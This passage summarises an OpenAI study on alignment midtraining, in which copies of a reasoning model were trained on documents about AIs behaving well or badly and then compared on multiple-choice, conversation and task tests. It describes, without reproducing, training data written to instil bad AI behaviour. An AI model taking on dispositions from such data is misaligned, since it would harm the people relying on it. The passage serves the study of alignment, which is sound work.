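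OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports weak effects in a more realistic setting. The researchers started with a model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well and a second on documents about AIs that behave badly. A third copy got neither set. They then trained all three to reason, using mathematics, coding and similar tasks.

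On multiple-choice questions about situations like those in the documents, the copies scored in the expected order. In tests based on conversations, the two copies that had read documents usually scored about the same, and at least as well as the copy that hadn't. The copy that had read about bad behaviour even did better on one test of concern for human well-being. When the models carried out tasks, the three copies' average scores didn't differ significantly. On the tests least like the documents, further reasoning training had a larger effect than the documents.

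OpenAI calls these results preliminary. The experiment used one set of fictional stories, added at one point in training, and deliberately left out the safety training that might have reinforced them. It also had no ambiguous examples for the documents to clarify, so it is a less direct test of whether a constraint can select between rules that fit the same data. Baines and colleagues cite more successful work at Anthropic, in which documents about a model's constitution improved its behaviour in situations its training hadn't covered, and some of the improvement lasted through later training.
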